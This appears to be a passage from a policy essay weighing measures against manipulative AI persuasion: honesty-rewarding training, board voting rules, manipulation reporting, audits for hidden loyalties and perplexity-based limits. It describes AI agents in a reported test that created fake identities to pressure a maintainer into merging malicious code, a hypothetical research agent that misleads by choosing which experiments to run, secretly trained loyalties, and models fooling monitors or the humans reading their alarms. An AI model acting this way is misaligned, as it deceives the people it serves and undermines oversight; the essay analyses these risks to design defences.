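Correctness needs to make up only about 17% of the score if the grader is perfect, but 67% if the grader is right 55% of the time. Better graders therefore matter at least as much as the decision to stop rewarding approval alone. Grading 100,000 answers would cost $2.5 million if an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes per answer, while users' ratings are almost free. The developer might also lose customers to a rival with a more flattering chatbot.

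A developer could also penalise manipulation directly, using people or another AI to detect it. But the model might then learn to manipulate in ways the detector misses. One such way, which Linch includes in his definition of persuasion, is choosing which true facts to collect. For example, an AI research agent trying to get a bigger training run could do the three experiments most likely to support one and never propose the experiment most likely to count against it. A detector that checked its reports would find nothing false.

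A penalty for manipulation would also not limit the honest dealmaking that Binder expects to become superhuman. To limit that, a developer would have to make the model less convincing even when it was right. Only someone who thinks persuasive ability is dangerous in itself has a reason to do this. Rewarding honesty makes sense on every view. It makes sense even on the research-first view, because people who automate research will depend on their AI's reports.

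### Before staff start using a model

Google requires safeguards against manipulation only before it releases a model to the public. Its staff may use the model earlier, and staff at an AI company control model training, security and the evidence that reaches the board. If persuasion were central, developers would test a model for manipulation before their own researchers began working with it.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company which trains a model that advances the frontier should wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The proposal is mainly about AI that improves itself, but a company could also use the wait to test how persuasive the model is.

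Suppose a company trains four such models a year, waits two weeks each time, and finds that each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Staff would keep using the old model during the wait, so each delay would set research back by about 2.3 days, for a total of just over nine days a year. A company would be reluctant to lose nine days if its rivals didn't, but such a delay is conceivable. Faisal reports that in late November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks.

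Some AI safety writers want to go further and let only a few designated people talk to a new model at first. These people would work in pairs, take regular breaks, and have no access to the company's code or computers. A weaker model could reword everything the new model wrote, in case its exact phrasing was part of the manipulation. Rewording would not help if the new model had left out an important fact.

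These restrictions would slow early testing, and the company would learn less about how the model does real work. They are justified only if a model might win over an experienced researcher within days. Someone worried about trust that builds over months would care more about the period after the wait, when the whole company is using the model.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Suppose an AI wants a company's five board members to approve a harmful plan and has a 30% chance of convincing each of them. Suppose also that each member has a 10% chance of mistakenly rejecting a good plan. If the members decide independently, the voting rule makes a large difference:

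| Votes needed | Harmful plan passes | Board blocks a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

Requiring all five board members to agree would be absurd for ordinary business, but it might make sense for a decision to hand over control of the company's research. If one member blocks a good plan, the board can reconsider it later.

If all five members rely on the same AI, and it convinces either all of them or none, the harmful plan passes 30% of the time under every rule. Extra votes therefore add little protection without independent advice. At least one member should hear from people who can read the company's original records, or from another developer's model that has read them. A second team of advisers might cost a company or ministry a million dollars a year, which is small compared with the stakes of such decisions.

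Voting twice, four weeks apart, would help protect a board against a single persuasive conversation, since most of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments faded within a month. It would help less against an AI adviser that talks to the members every day, unless they kept the adviser out of their discussions between the votes. The board would also need an exception for emergencies, which an AI could try to exploit by making an ordinary decision look like an emergency.

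Reporting attempted manipulation is easier than any of this, and in the earlier example of an AI looking for an ally in government, reporting greatly reduced the AI's chance of success. There is already a precedent. In its *Incident Report*, Britain's AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. According to Civil Service World, the agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

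The maintainer was a volunteer, but was in much the same position as a board member with the deciding vote, because the agents had only one person to get past. A second reviewer would have made their task harder. Publishing the incident lets other maintainers watch for the same trick, but no general rule requires companies to report every such attempt.

A company could set up its own reporting system at little cost. If 5,000 staff each have 20 conversations a day with an AI, and a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, reviewers will get 100 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, or roughly a day's work for two people. The bigger difficulty is that people don't like to report that a chatbot nearly fooled them, so the company would have to make clear that nobody will be penalized for reporting it.

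### Disclosure, audits and persuasion for hire

European law restricts some harmful manipulation, but most disclosure rules only require telling people that they are dealing with an AI, which barely reduces its persuasive effect. Showing people a chatbot's instructions halved that effect in one experiment, so a better rule would make persuaders disclose who is paying and what they want. Honest advertisers could comply at almost no cost. Fraudsters would ignore the rule, but prosecutors could prove a missing disclosure more easily than psychological harm.

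Disclosure does not help if the assistant has a hidden loyalty, meaning someone has secretly trained it to favour a person, company or country. Suppose it slants one answer in a thousand. An auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one slanted answer, and with 5,000 questions the chance is over 99%, but the auditor still has to recognise the slant. If the assistant slants its answers only for three particular officials, random questions will never reveal it, so the auditor would also have to examine the training data and the model's internal workings.

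Companies will resist giving outsiders that much access to their secrets. But Faisal reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has proposed placing independent auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements of models that outsiders can't use. The same auditors could look for hidden loyalties. These audits should appeal to people who hold the research-first view, because a model with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to successors it helps train. They should also appeal to sceptics such as LeCun, who worry more about companies controlling information than about clever arguments.

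Governments could go further and limit persuasion for hire, for example by banning companies from selling chatbots that argue for whatever a client wants. This would affect many businesses. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimated in 2021 that digital advertising was worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda tens of billions. A ban in one country also would not stop foreign propagandists. If AI persuades as poorly outside experiments as the midterm campaigns suggest, a ban would prevent little persuasion despite its large economic cost.

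### What restrictions could suppress

A chatbot that helps tenants argue for repairs uses the same skills as one that sells them worthless insurance. Restrictions on persuasive AI could therefore take away help from people who have a good case but can't afford to hire someone to make it. In the United States, a ban on AI political advocacy would probably also face a constitutional challenge.

Barnes gives a reason to think that restrictions on AI would affect some opinions more than others. She notes that people in American universities, journalism, technology companies and creative work are more left-leaning, cosmopolitan and secular than the public. Populist views therefore have fewer skilled writers, and AI could fill part of that gap. Limiting AI would protect the views that already have more skilled writers. Someone who dislikes populism might welcome this, but it would be hard to defend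 as a neutral safety measure.

Someone also has to decide what counts as manipulation, and the developer is the obvious candidate. An AI company could class strong criticism of AI companies as manipulative while letting its own lobbyists use the same model. A government in charge of the decision would face the same temptation with criticism of its ministers.

The best response is to restrict methods of persuasion and leave conclusions alone. Parts of Simon's distinction between persuasion and manipulation are easy to apply. A regulator can check whether a source exists, whether an account belongs to a real person, or whether a client has paid for a message, without deciding who is right about, say, immigration. Misleading omissions are harder to police, because the regulator would have to judge which facts were important. Rules about them should probably cover only narrow cases, such as an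 AI advising a board or ministry, where the client can say in advance what the adviser must include.

Restrictions on persuasion could also remove benefits. A model made half as persuasive on every subject might be only half as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories or helping doctors encourage vaccination. A rule against inventing sources would preserve most of these benefits, because a model can argue for a correct answer without inventing any.

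### Whether a limit on perplexity would register persuasion

A limit on general capability might avoid these disputes, because nobody would have to decide which arguments were fair. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers often report its logarithm, called loss.

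Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on limits and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number or say who would check that companies complied.

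Perplexity would reflect some of what makes a model persuasive, because training with more computing power normally lowers perplexity and generally made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. That later training can matter more for persuasion. If OpenAI built its two versions of GPT-4o on the same pretrained model, they had the same perplexity, although the later one was much more persuasive.

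Loss also tracks general capability poorly. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with losses between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit that blocked models with losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

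In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Across 19 open models, scores on the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could slow progress to about half its current speed (plausibly 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if companies respond by putting all their effort into post-training.

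Nobody has published a similar estimate for persuasion. A researcher could make one by replacing the capability score with each model's persuasive effect. Measuring perplexity on speeches or conversations would probably not fix the problem, since Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web pages and other text.

A limit could even make persuasion worse. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that it might push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training, and flattery comes from post-training on user approval. Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These don't measure persuasion either. A model that can't hide from an automated monitor might still convince the human who reads the alarm that nothing is wrong. Trials with trusted assistants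 would fill that gap in either company's plan.

### Reasoning tools and field monitoring

Research funders could support tools that help people judge what they read. Barnes suggested building truthful AI systems that people could use as filters, and gave the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked up answers on the web and cited its sources. She also wanted ways for people to verify that they were talking to a human. Such checks would have helped the maintainer the agents tried to pressure.

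Such tools can do harm. The AI warden that protected people from manipulation also made them reject some honest advice. Funders should therefore judge a tool by whether it improves people's decisions, both when advisers are honest and when they are not. They should not rely on whether people enjoy using it, because it might only be flattering them.

Field monitoring is the other obvious gap. A research group could pay 5,000 people $10 a month to share their conversations with AI, for $600,000 a year plus staff. It could see how often assistants bring up politics, whether their advice changes when a company updates a model, and what users do next. The data would be very private, so the group would need strong security. It should also let people remove any conversation before sharing the rest, although that would hide some of the most interesting cases.

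People who put research first also have a reason to fund this, because the results would help test Tadepalli's suggestion that high scores on tasks without clear answers may not carry over to the real world.

### Which measures every view supports

Few of the people who hold these views have ranked the measures, so the table shows what each view seems to imply.

| Measure | Main cost | Who has reason to support it |
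|---|---|---|
| Long trials with trusted assistants | About $1 million and six months | Every view |
| Training that rewards honesty over approval | Expert graders, some lost customers | Every view |
| Independent advice and extra votes on irreversible decisions | Slower decisions, some good plans blocked | Every view |
| Reporting attempted manipulation | Staff time, false alarms | Every view |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Access to company secrets | Every view |
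| Field monitoring | About $1 million a year, less privacy | Every view |
| Disclosure of sponsors and aims | Small for honest advertisers | Every view, though research-first strategists have little at stake |
| Reasoning tools | Development, some good advice rejected | Mainly the persuasion and trust views |
| Persuasion tests before internal use | Days of delay per model | The persuasion and trust views, and the others if the tests are quick |
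| A few designated people for first contact | Slow and limited early testing | Only if persuasion is central |
| Making models less persuasive in general | Lost benefits, weaker advocacy | Only if persuasion is central |
| Limits on persuasion for hire | Lost business and speech | Only if persuasion is central |

Most of the measures that are justified on every view also protect well against an AI that is merely mistaken. A board that gets a second opinion will also catch some honest errors, which may justify the effort even if no AI ever tries to manipulate anyone. The measures that are justified only if persuasion is central mostly restrict what AI can say or who can talk to it, and part of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

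Linch's argument that people should do much more about persuasion doesn't require all twelve measures. Someone could agree with it, adopt the first nine, and still oppose a ban on persuasion for hire because of the ban's effect on speech.

### How much effort persuasion would merit

The size of the separate persuasion problem matters for the disputed measures and for research budgets. Suppose each doubling of effort on a problem removes the same amount of risk, so that returns are logarithmic. If a problem has size s and tractability t, the benefit of spending e on it is s × t × log(e), and one more dollar is worth s × t / e. A budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each problem is equally valuable, so each problem should get a share proportional to s × t.

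Barnes's guess was that persuasion is about a tenth the size of alignment. If the two are equally tractable, persuasion should get one eleventh of the combined total, or 9%. Out of $100 million, that would be about $9 million. Other assumptions change the answer a great deal:

| Persuasion compared with alignment | Persuasion's share |
|---|---|
| A hundredth of the size, equally tractable | 1% |
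| A tenth of the size, a third as tractable | 3% |
| A tenth of the size, equally tractable | 9% |
| A tenth of the size, three times as tractable | 23% |
| A tenth of the size, ten times as tractable | 50% |
| A tenth of the size, but the work also reduces a quarter of alignment risk | 26% |

The last row uses Barnes's other figure, for the share of alignment failures that involve persuasion across society. It assumes that work on persuasion reduces the risk in those scenarios as much as alignment work does. This is generous to persuasion work, because an AI might still succeed by hacking.

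In this calculation, the best use of the next dollar also depends on current spending. If only $2 million of the $100 million went to persuasion, the next dollar would do about five times as much good there as in alignment, even though persuasion is the smaller problem. Nobody seems to have counted how much strategists spend on persuasion, so we can't say how far current spending is from 9%.

Assuming logarithmic returns is a poor guide for very small budgets. Under that assumption, a funder with $1 million would set aside about $91,000 for persuasion, too little to pay for a six-month trial of trusted assistants. The funder would do better to join with other funders or to write one of the missing threat models, which needs only a researcher's time.

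Adding other priorities would also shrink persuasion's share of effort. Linch now leans towards giving a pause in AI development higher priority than he did before. If campaigning for a pause deserved as much effort as alignment, persuasion would get one part in 21, or about 5%. But governments would have to agree to a pause and maintain it, and an AI company or a misaligned AI that wanted to prevent one would try to persuade the same officials as the campaigners.

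How much persuasion matters also depends on how long AI will need people. Clark describes a discussion of when AI could run its own factories, mines and robots without human labour. Cotra thinks this could happen within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. If Lee is right, an AI that seized power would have to keep people cooperative for decades, so persuasion would deserve a much larger share of the effort than if Cotra is right.
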